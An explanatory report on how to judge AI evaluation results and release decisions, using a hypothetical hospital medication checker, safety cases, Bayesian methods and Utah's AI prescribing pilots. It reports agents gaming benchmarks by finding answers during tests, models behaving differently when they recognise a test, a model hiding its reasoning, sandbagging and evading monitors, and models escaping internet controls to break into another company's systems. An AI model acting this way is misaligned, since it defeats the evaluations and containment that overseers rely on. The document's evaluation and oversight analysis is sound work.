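Longer tasks give a system more chances to go wrong. METR measures an agent's capability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Task length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. A 50% success rate is a sensible threshold for comparing models but far too low for most uses, so a reviewer needs to know how much shorter tasks must be for the agent to succeed nearly always.

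The simplest model assumes that every minute of work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. If h is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), and the longest task that the agent completes with probability s is

t = h × ln(s) / ln(0.5)

For a hypothetical agent with a time horizon of 20 hours, this gives the following lengths.

| Success rate required | Longest task |
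|---|---|
| 50% | 20 hours |
| 80% | 6.4 hours |
| 90% | 3 hours |
| 99% | 17 minutes |
| 99.99% | 10 seconds |

Under this model, an agent that can do half of all tasks that take a person 20 hours would meet a limit of one failure in 10,000 only on tasks that take a person 10 seconds. It may therefore be too unreliable to check prescriptions, even if it seems more than capable of doing so.

The calculation shows how fast the task length can shrink, but it isn't a forecast. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes would do better on long tasks than the formula implies. It could do worse on short tasks, because some failures don't depend on length. The formula predicts that the same agent would fail a one-minute task about once in 1,700 attempts, yet the best model in *Humanity's First Exam* failed about one in 45 questions that typically take a person about a minute. Those questions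 were chosen to be hard for models, but they show that a reviewer can't infer success on short tasks from success on long ones. It is safer to measure success on tasks of the length the system will do in deployment.

### When the test is at fault

A score can also be wrong because of how the test was built or run. Leakage is the best-known example. If the questions and answers appear in a model's training data, the model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. Public benchmarks are especially exposed because developers train models on text from the web. Kelly and colleagues kept all but 112 of their 544 questions private, but outsiders can't inspect a private test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in private tests.

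Agents can also find answers during the test, so keeping the test out of the training data is not enough when an agent has web access. When Princeton University researchers audited their set-up for GAIA, they found that each task's input file included the correct answer. The agent was supposed to receive only the question, but it could open the folder containing the whole file. In many other cases, agents went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the benchmark to look for the answers. The researchers removed the answers from the files and blocked the common copies.

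The same audit found faults that made agents look worse than they were. Every task involving an Excel spreadsheet failed because the scaffold lacked a software component, so the scores on those tasks didn't measure the model's skill. Such faults reduce a test's validity, meaning how well it measures what its name suggests. Reading a sample of the failed cases in full is a good way to find them. If the program never received the patient's record in ten of the vendor's 40 wrong answers, the 98% measures the record system as well as the checker.

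File paths in the GAIA set-up also contained the benchmark's name, which effectively revealed to the agent that it was being tested. A model that recognizes a test may not behave as it would in ordinary use. For example, it may follow rules more carefully. Its score would then describe only its behaviour under test conditions, and a larger test of the same kind would not fix this problem. Evaluators can remove obvious clues, make test cases look like ordinary work, and compare the results with the system's behaviour after deployment.

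Errors in the test itself can also distort scores. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy rose significantly on these tasks. Calibration also improved, because an agent looks overconfident when its confident, correct answers are marked wrong.

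For *Humanity's First Exam*, one language model graded the answers and a second reviewed those marked wrong. The second model classified only 3% of them as possibly acceptable, which suggests that few answers were failed unfairly. But the review did not cover answers marked right, so it could not find wrong answers that the grader had passed. A hospital should worry more about those. If a grader misses one serious error in ten, the true rate of serious errors is about 11% higher than the measured rate.

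Evaluators must also decide how to count a refusal. Claude Opus 5.5's family score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% if refusals and other missing answers counted as correct. Kelly and colleagues count them as failures because the questions were harmless. Pan and colleagues would count it as a success when a system recognizes that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. Both choices are reasonable for their purpose. A medication checker that refers doubtful prescriptions to a pharmacist is working as intended, unless it refers more than pharmacists have time to review.

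Even the formula for a score can be wrong. An early version of the Princeton team's outcome consistency gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so four successes out of five scored the same as a near-even split. Four readers independently spotted the mistake, and the team corrected it. With five runs, the corrected score is still slightly too high, since an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

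Finally, many tests are too small for the conclusions people draw from them. A score of 98% on 2,000 randomly chosen cases has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points at 95% confidence, while a score of 80% on 26 tasks has a margin of about 15 points. Running each task five times reduces the error from chance variation between runs, but it can't show how the agent would do on other tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Sol's family score was 86.9% and Gemini 4 Neon's was 85.8%, each with a margin of more than five points, so the order of the two could easily be due to chance. Reviewers should also check what published error bars represent. Those of Rabanser and colleagues show one standard error, which is about half the width of a 95% interval.

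### When even a perfect score leaves the decision open

A test with none of these faults may still fail to settle whether to deploy a system. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, offer a way to check. Their rule is that a benchmark is complete for a decision only if all candidates with the same evidence call for the same action. In symbols,

D = φ ∘ E

where E gives the evidence the benchmark records about each candidate, D gives the right action for it, and φ is a rule that picks the action from the evidence alone. If two candidates have the same evidence but need different actions, no such rule exists.

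Suppose two medication checkers each get 1,960 of 2,000 test cases right. One makes 40 needless warnings about harmless duplicates. The other makes 35 needless warnings and misses five deadly drug combinations. A hospital could consider the first but should reject the second, yet a report that gives only the score, or the score with an error bar calculated from it, would be the same for both. The hospital also needs to know how many serious errors each checker made.

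Mansouri and Arai applied the rule to public scientific datasets, including Tox21, which contains laboratory test results for chemical compounds. They grouped compounds that had the same results on seven of the tests and asked whether those results determined the outcome of another test, which measures a stress response in cells. A group was mixed if its compounds had different outcomes on that test. The mixed share was 97.9%.

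That figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because one unusual compound is enough to make a large group mixed. Going with the majority in each group gave the wrong decision for only 1.19% of new compounds. A more cautious procedure cut the errors to 0.027%, but it decided just 0.66% of compounds from the existing evidence and ran the missing test on the rest. Most of the improvement came from measuring the answer directly. The researchers calculate that the extra testing is worth doing only if a test costs less than 1.18% of what a wrong decision costs.

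The case for more evidence was stronger in JARVIS, a database of materials. The benchmark measured how well models predicted a material's formation energy, but the decision depended on its band gap, an electrical property. Going with the majority was wrong 20.3% of the time. Deciding 2.46% of cases immediately and measuring the band gap in the rest reduced the error rate to 0.128%, which was worthwhile if a measurement cost less than 20.7% as much as a wrong decision. In all 50 random divisions of the data, the model with the smallest benchmark error was not the one that did best under the cautious procedure.

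These examples involve chemicals, materials and image classifiers, not language models or agents, so the percentages don't directly apply to a medication checker. The rule applies to any test, though, and it also explains why measuring a benchmark result more precisely may not help. In an artificial example, the researchers controlled how far the benchmark and the decision depended on different properties. At the largest difference they tried, knowing the benchmark result perfectly settled the decision in only 45.4% of cases.

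### What a score does predict

Test scores still have some value. Across the 15 agents on the Princeton tracker, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, although some of that comes from the overlap between accuracy and the predictability score. In *Humanity's First Exam*, ranking the 18 models by their score on one attempt instead of their family score swaps only two pairs of adjacent models. A buyer who wants a shortlist can reasonably start with single-attempt scores.

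The scores are much less informative about how reliable any one of those models will be. If every attempt failed independently, GPT-6.2 Astra, with a score of 97.8%, would have a 70% chance of giving 16 right answers in a row, and Claude Opus 5.5, with 91.2%, would have a 23% chance. The actual figures were 92.4% and 63.0%. The estimates were too low because failures concentrated on particular questions. The gap between the models was 6.6 points on one attempt but 29.4 points over a family, and the two original scores were not enough to calculate the larger gap.

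Predicting performance in real use is even harder, because the cases and the people change as well as the number of attempts. The accuracy of these predictions can vary a lot, even between medical models from the same vendor. Epic's own testing predicted very well how its patient deterioration index would perform elsewhere, but was a poor predictor for its first sepsis model. A reviewer who saw only Epic's figures had little reason to trust those for one model more than those for the other.

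Tests built from real traffic remove part of this uncertainty. The developer or buyer takes a random sample of recent cases and runs the new system on them without letting its output affect anyone, as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's second sepsis model. The sample has the right mix of cases because it comes from real use. It will still miss whatever changes after the system goes live, such as new drugs or users who learn to phrase requests differently. In a recorded conversation, the user was replying to the old system, so the replay becomes unrealistic once the new system gives a different answer. The test also needs a good way to judge the answers, and users' ratings were not one in OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update.

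The hospital can check whether the vendor's test predicts performance there by forecasting the number of errors in a sample of its own cases and then counting them. If the vendor's 98% accuracy holds there, a random sample of 2,000 cases should contain about 40 errors, though chance variation in the vendor's and hospital's samples could put the count anywhere from about 23 to 57. If pharmacists find 80, the vendor's score was a poor guide to this hospital, and the reviewers should give little weight to the vendor's next score until they know why.

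## Combining the evidence into a release decision

The invented hospital's reviewers now have only partial evidence, and no single piece of it shows that the checker meets the limit of one serious error in 10,000 cases. They could set out the evidence as a written argument, combine it in a probability calculation, test the checker together with the pharmacists, or release the checker in stages and learn from each stage. Many real decisions use more than one of these methods.

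### Safety cases

A good safety case records its claim, evidence and argument, along with rebuttals, which are reasons the argument might fail. If pharmacists have already compared the two versions of the checker on the pilot's prescriptions, the vendor might write this small safety case.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On the kinds of prescription the pilot covered, the new version makes at most one serious error in 10,000 cases. |
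| Evidence | The old version handled 10,000 pilot cases without a serious error. Pharmacists reviewed every case where the versions disagreed and found no serious error by the new one. |
| Argument | The new version would also have had a clean pilot, and the hospital's prescriptions of these kinds resemble the pilot's. |
| Rebuttal | By the rule of three, 10,000 clean cases support a limit of only 3 in 10,000. |

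The rebuttal succeeds, so the vendor has to change something. It could test another 20,000 cases or change the claim to include the pharmacists. If the pharmacists check every prescription and catch at least two thirds of the checker's serious errors, a rate of 3 in 10,000 becomes at most 1 in 10,000 for patients. The vendor has no evidence yet about how many of these errors the pharmacists catch, but the hospital now knows to measure it.

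Waymo's safety case for a new release is separate from its published crash record. The safety case predicts how software that has not yet carried passengers will perform, whereas the crash record covers earlier releases. Keeping them separate makes sense because 100 million miles on earlier releases could not have revealed the school-bus fault introduced in August 2025. But the record should still be used to check the predictions. If a release crashes more often than predicted, something in the safety case was wrong, even if the cars still crash less often than human drivers. Outsiders can't make this comparison because Waymo does not publish its targets.

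OpenAI requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before staff can use the model in their ordinary work, and another before its public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company first tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Some of these tests replay staff coding sessions to see what the new model would do, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, examines the alerts that monitors raised during staff use and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers.

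Each stage needs new evidence because the protections change. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model and monitoring it. Once staff use the model in their work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so a model that was safe in isolation may no longer be safe. The company then depends more on the model's own behaviour, on filters that block dangerous requests, and on monitoring.

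In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and does not describe its current practice as a full safety case. It says they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

A rebuttal can weaken several parts of a safety argument at once, as in OpenAI's case for GPT-6 Astra. *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection when told to, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI replies that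 these results come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that its other evaluations show Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Those evaluations are relevant, but they are less reliable if the model can hide its abilities or intentions during a test, so the reply can't fully answer the concern.

### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

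The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them know the answer they are supposed to reach. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She recommends that they look for ways the system could be unsafe.

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but writing it had become a paperwork exercise, and it missed the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the work had suffered from a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because Nimrods had flown successfully for 30 years. People used that record as a proxy for reliability, and their confidence in it discouraged them from looking for the fault.

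Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and clearer, and having people who knew the aircraft write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that writers would concentrate on what could go wrong. Other defenders say that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to attack, and that a company can pay someone to attack it. They can also point out that vendors have an incentive to reach a favourable answer under any kind of standard, and can choose easy test cases just as they can choose convenient arguments.

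These replies show that safety cases can be improved, but they don't remove the incentive. A hospital can reduce the problem by asking the vendor, before any testing, which results would make the vendor withdraw its claim. It can also ask how often the vendor's own process has stopped a release. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI says it has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could satisfy its own safety standards. This is some evidence that its reviews can lead it to refuse a release, though only the company knows how many doubtful models passed.

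### Starting from what reviewers already believe

A safety case can be sound without showing how confident its readers should be. A Bayesian calculation gives a number. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 90% chance that the checker makes one serious error in 100,000 cases, and a 10% chance that it makes one in 5,000, which is twice the hospital's limit. At the lower error rate, the checker has a 90% chance of completing 10,000 cases without a serious error. At the higher rate, the chance is 13.5%. After 10,000 clean cases, the probability of the higher rate is

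(0.1 × 0.135) / (0.1 × 0.135 + 0.9 × 0.905) ≈ 1.6%

The reviewer can now be 98.4% sure that the checker meets the limit, after testing a third of the cases that the rule of three requires. Fewer cases were enough because the reviewer was already confident at the start. Someone who started out thinking the two rates were equally likely would still give the higher one a 13% chance, and someone who started out 90% sure of the higher rate would give it 57%.

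The calculation also assumes that only two error rates are possible. The true rate might be one in 9,000, which is just over the limit and much harder to tell apart from a good rate. Few reviewers could justify a complete list of possible rates with a probability for each, and when a test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on that list.

Conservative Bayesian inference lets reviewers use only the beliefs they can defend. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied it to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. A reviewer might state only that they are 90% sure the failure rate is no more than one in 100,000. The method then gives the lowest confidence compatible with that statement, as in Salako and Zhao's work on correlated tests.

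For a clean record, the worst case is easy to find. The remaining 10% of belief goes to a failure rate just above the limit, because a system that barely misses the limit is the unacceptable system most likely to produce a clean record. The 90% goes to a rate of exactly one in 100,000, the acceptable rate least likely to do so. After n clean cases, the reviewer's confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

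θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

where p is the limit, ε is the stricter rate the reviewer believes the system has probably achieved, and θ is the reviewer's initial confidence in that belief. The table shows how many clean cases the hospital would need to be 95% sure that its limit is met.

| Initial confidence in a rate of 1 in 100,000 or better | Clean cases needed if the only alternative is 1 in 5,000 | Clean cases needed under the worst case |
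|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,900 | 8,300 |
| 50% | 15,500 | 32,700 |
| 10% | 27,100 | 57,100 |

Zhao and colleagues compared the Bayesian method with RAND's calculation that self-driving cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The Bayesian method needs 69 million miles if reviewers are 90% sure beforehand that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if they are only 10% sure. By the formula, it needs about as many miles as RAND's calculation if reviewers start out about 50% sure. The two results are not quite comparable because RAND's 95% is a confidence level, while the Bayesian 95% is the reviewer's degree of belief about this particular car.

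The initial 90% needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from a simple safety system that monitors the car and can stop it. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods if it does not use machine learning. The hospital's equivalent might be a fixed rule that blocks any dose above a set maximum, which would justify confidence about overdoses but not about drug interactions. The reviewers would still have to consider whether the cases were independent, since Salako and Zhao showed that even a small suspicion of correlated tests can matter a lot.

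A single failure can greatly increase the amount of testing this method requires. In their example, Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one death in 10^15 miles, and the stated beliefs allow for a car that good. A death in such a car would be extremely unlikely, so in the worst case a single death is strong evidence that the car never met its target. By their formula, one death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million under RAND's method. Reviewers who find this excessive can set a less extreme lower limit on the death rate, but they have to justify it.

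Zhao's group extended the approach in 2020 to cars that move to less demanding roads, and related work by its members covers a new version that reviewers expect to be better than the old one. Suppose the hospital's reviewers are 90% sure that the old checker's serious error rate was at most 1 in 100,000 cases, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse at their hospital. The two 10% doubts add up to at most 20%, so the reviewers can be at least 80% sure that the new version meets the same rate. They would then need about 17,300 clean cases of their own, which is about twice as many as if they were 90% sure of the new version, but far fewer than 30,000.

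### Testing the system together with its reviewers

In many jobs, people will check some of an AI system's work. *READY or Not*, a September 2026 paper from Scale AI, proposes testing the agent and its human reviewers as one system. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, demonstrate the method on clinical audits, in which an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The method, called READY, has five steps:

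1. Define success. Here, the agent's answer has to match the reference answer, which may be yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate".
2. Run each agent on all the cases and record its answers and how confident it says it is. The study used 16 agents and 750 cases.
3. Divide the cases at random into two halves, with 375 in each.
4. Use the first half to choose a confidence threshold. The system accepts answers at or above the threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. The evaluators choose the threshold that needs the least human review while reaching the reliability target plus a margin of five percentage points.
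5. Freeze the threshold and test it on the second half. The agent qualifies only if the 95% lower bound on the whole system's reliability meets the target.

The reliability of the whole system is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 90%.

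On the first half of the cases, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right by itself and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a clinician, while Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%, or 96 fewer per 1,000 cases. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. It was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. As a result, about 84% of the answers accepted from Sonnet 5 without review were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

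The exact review percentages are less informative than they look, because an agent that uses only a few confidence values offers only a few possible thresholds. This is partly why Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 overshot the target, with estimated reliabilities of 85.6% and 82.8%. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate on the first half of the cases, and Qwen was better at identifying its mistakes. Yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold was far stricter than necessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values and qualified only by sending every case to a clinician. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents over a range of targets.

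Testing on the second half was useful because a hospital that chose a threshold and measured its reliability on the same cases would often approve a system that didn't meet its target. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases for review and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, just above the target, but its lower bound was 72.5%, so it did not qualify. Over the full range of targets, 95% of the chosen thresholds qualified with the five-point margin, but only 46% would have qualified without it.

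Scale AI sells data, evaluation and AI services to businesses, so it could benefit if companies adopted a procedure like this one. The researchers published their method and disclosed its largest assumption, that clinicians would get 90% of the reviewed cases right. No clinician reviewed the cases in the study.

READY reports how accurate the reviewing clinicians must be for each result to hold. Sonnet 5 would qualify if they got at least 67.7% of their cases right, while the threshold for GPT-5.4 is 80.5%. Suppose half of the answers sent for review are right, and the clinicians leave 95% of the right answers alone but correct only half of the wrong ones. After review, 72.5% of the answers would be right, which is enough for Sonnet 5 to qualify but not GPT-5.4.

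### How well people catch an AI system's mistakes

There are good reasons to doubt that reviewers will catch nearly all errors. Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies that found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI working alone. This doesn't show that review makes an AI system's work worse, since a combination can improve on the AI and still fall short of an expert working alone. But it is a reason not to assume that a person and an AI system will make up for each other's weaknesses. Chatrath and colleagues also cite researchers who warn that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when the people involved can't do the checking.

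In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested how wrong AI suggestions affect radiologists' accuracy. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. The cases were experimental, and the suggestions were wrong much more often than a good product's would be. Readers could be less alert to wrong suggestions in real use, where they would be rarer.

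Reviewers may also do worse on the cases an agent sends them than on ordinary ones, because the threshold selects cases that were difficult for the agent. The hospital should therefore measure its pharmacists on the kinds of case they will review, with the checker's answer visible. If they resolve 90 out of 100 such cases correctly, the hospital can be 95% confident only that their true accuracy is at least about 84%. Under READY, the hospital would use 84% in the calculation.

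Reviewers' accuracy also limits how reliable the whole system can be. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, and the agent is right less often than that on unreviewed answers, no threshold can raise the system's accuracy above 90%. READY also allows a separate limit on severe failures. The hospital would need to use it, because the hospital's limit of one serious error in 10,000 cases is far stricter than anything in the clinical audit study.

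### Utah's prescribing pilots

Staged release produces new evidence while limiting the number of people a bad system can harm. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

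An earlier Utah pilot lets Doctronic's software renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The table shows what an error-free record at each of these points would establish if each patient were an independent case and the physicians noticed every error.

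| Point in the pilot | Upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence | Chance of a clean record if 1 case in 100 is wrong | Chance of a clean record if 1 case in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, 100 patients | 3% | 37% | 90% |
| Nolla, 500 patients | 0.6% | 0.7% | 61% |
| Doctronic, 250 patients | 1.2% | 8% | 78% |
| Doctronic, 1,250 patients | 0.24% | Less than 0.001% | 29% |

The first 100 patients would expose a very poor system, but a system that gets one prescription in 100 wrong has a better than one in three chance of passing. By the 500th patient, such a system would almost certainly have made a mistake. Neither stage is long enough to find errors that occur once in several thousand prescriptions.

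The table also helps to show how much harm the next stage could do. After n clean cases, the error rate could be as high as about 3/n, so the next m cases could be expected to contain up to 3m/n errors. When Nolla's pilot grows from 100 patients to 500, the 400 new patients could be expected to receive up to 12 wrong prescriptions, which physicians would find only afterward. That may be acceptable for creams on a short list, but not for a blood thinner. To expect no more than one error in each new stage, a developer could increase its total number of cases by only a third each time, so going from 100 cases to 30,000 would take about 20 stages.

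According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, Doctronic has to complete 250 reviewed renewals in each class of drug before it can prescribe that class without prior approval, so a long record on one class can't justify autonomy on another. After that, physicians check a random sample of about 10% of renewals. If one renewal in 1,000 were wrong, the sample would include, on average, one bad renewal for every 10,000 issued, so reviewers could take a long time to notice the problem.

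Physicians judge whether they agree with the prescription, not how the patient does afterward. A patient who reacts badly to an acne cream may not report it for weeks. Each stage therefore needs enough time for harm to appear, as well as enough patients.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software generally agreed with physicians in its first five months, though the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data. Utah has begun an independent review. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, considers the pilot's safeguards meaningful. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) urges wariness and calls the state's approach a flawed playbook. Some of that caution is warranted, because a clean record of this length can't show that a system is safe enough to prescribe drugs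 with rare, severe side effects. The pilots can still justify gradually reducing oversight for low-risk treatments.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla's permission to 12 months and requires all parties to sign any change to the safety protocol. Nolla can't use its terms of service to avoid liability for physical harm. Under the agreement, the permission is not an endorsement by the state, so a competitor or a hospital shouldn't treat it as evidence that the product is reliable.

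### When to stop, and whether stopping is enough

Staged release works only if someone can stop it. A stopping rule, set in advance, defines which results will pause the release and which will end it. Without one, people who have already invested in a product can explain away each failure as it occurs.

The withdrawal rule should fit the amount of evidence. If the hospital withdrew the checker after any serious error, an excellent checker that makes one in every 100,000 cases would have a 26% chance of being withdrawn within 30,000 cases. The hospital could instead pause and investigate after the first serious error, and withdraw the checker only after a second within the same stage of 10,000 cases. The excellent checker would then have about a 0.5% chance of being withdrawn in that stage. A checker that made a serious error in every 1,000 cases would almost certainly be withdrawn, but one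 with an error rate three times the hospital's limit would have a 20% chance of staying in use. For some errors, such as approving a combination of drugs known to be deadly, one case is enough to justify stopping.

If the vendor repairs the checker after a pause, the count should start again unless the vendor can show that the old cases still apply. Otherwise the vendor could fix each failure as it appeared and present the remaining cases as one clean record, even though no single version of the system had handled them all.

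Rollback means returning to the previous version or to the old way of working. The harm before a rollback depends on the failure rate, the number of cases per hour and the time it takes to notice the problem and stop the system. Stopping the system can take much longer than noticing the problem. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI has since built a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If the control system fails, output from OpenAI's most advanced research models also stops.

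The hospital's rollback plan would need pharmacists who can still do the whole job without the checker. If the hospital cuts their number or they lose practice, it may be unable to roll back. The hospital should also record which version of the checker handled each prescription, so that staff can find and recheck patients who may have received a wrong prescription.

A rollback prevents further failures but can't undo earlier ones. A hospital can correct a needless warning but not a fatal overdose, and a company that has published a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) can't recall every copy. Waiting for irreversible failures like these is not an acceptable way to learn how often they happen. A small rollout stage is also unlikely to reveal the rare ones. An error that kills one patient in 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of appearing among the first 500.

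Staged release also assumes that a failure will harm only the people in the current stage. In July 2026, during one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were still in research, the stage with the fewest intended users, yet the harm reached another company. Developers therefore need strong evidence that containment works before the first stage begins. The hospital's equivalent is to test the checker on every drug combination known to be deadly, using stored or constructed cases, before it handles real patients' prescriptions.
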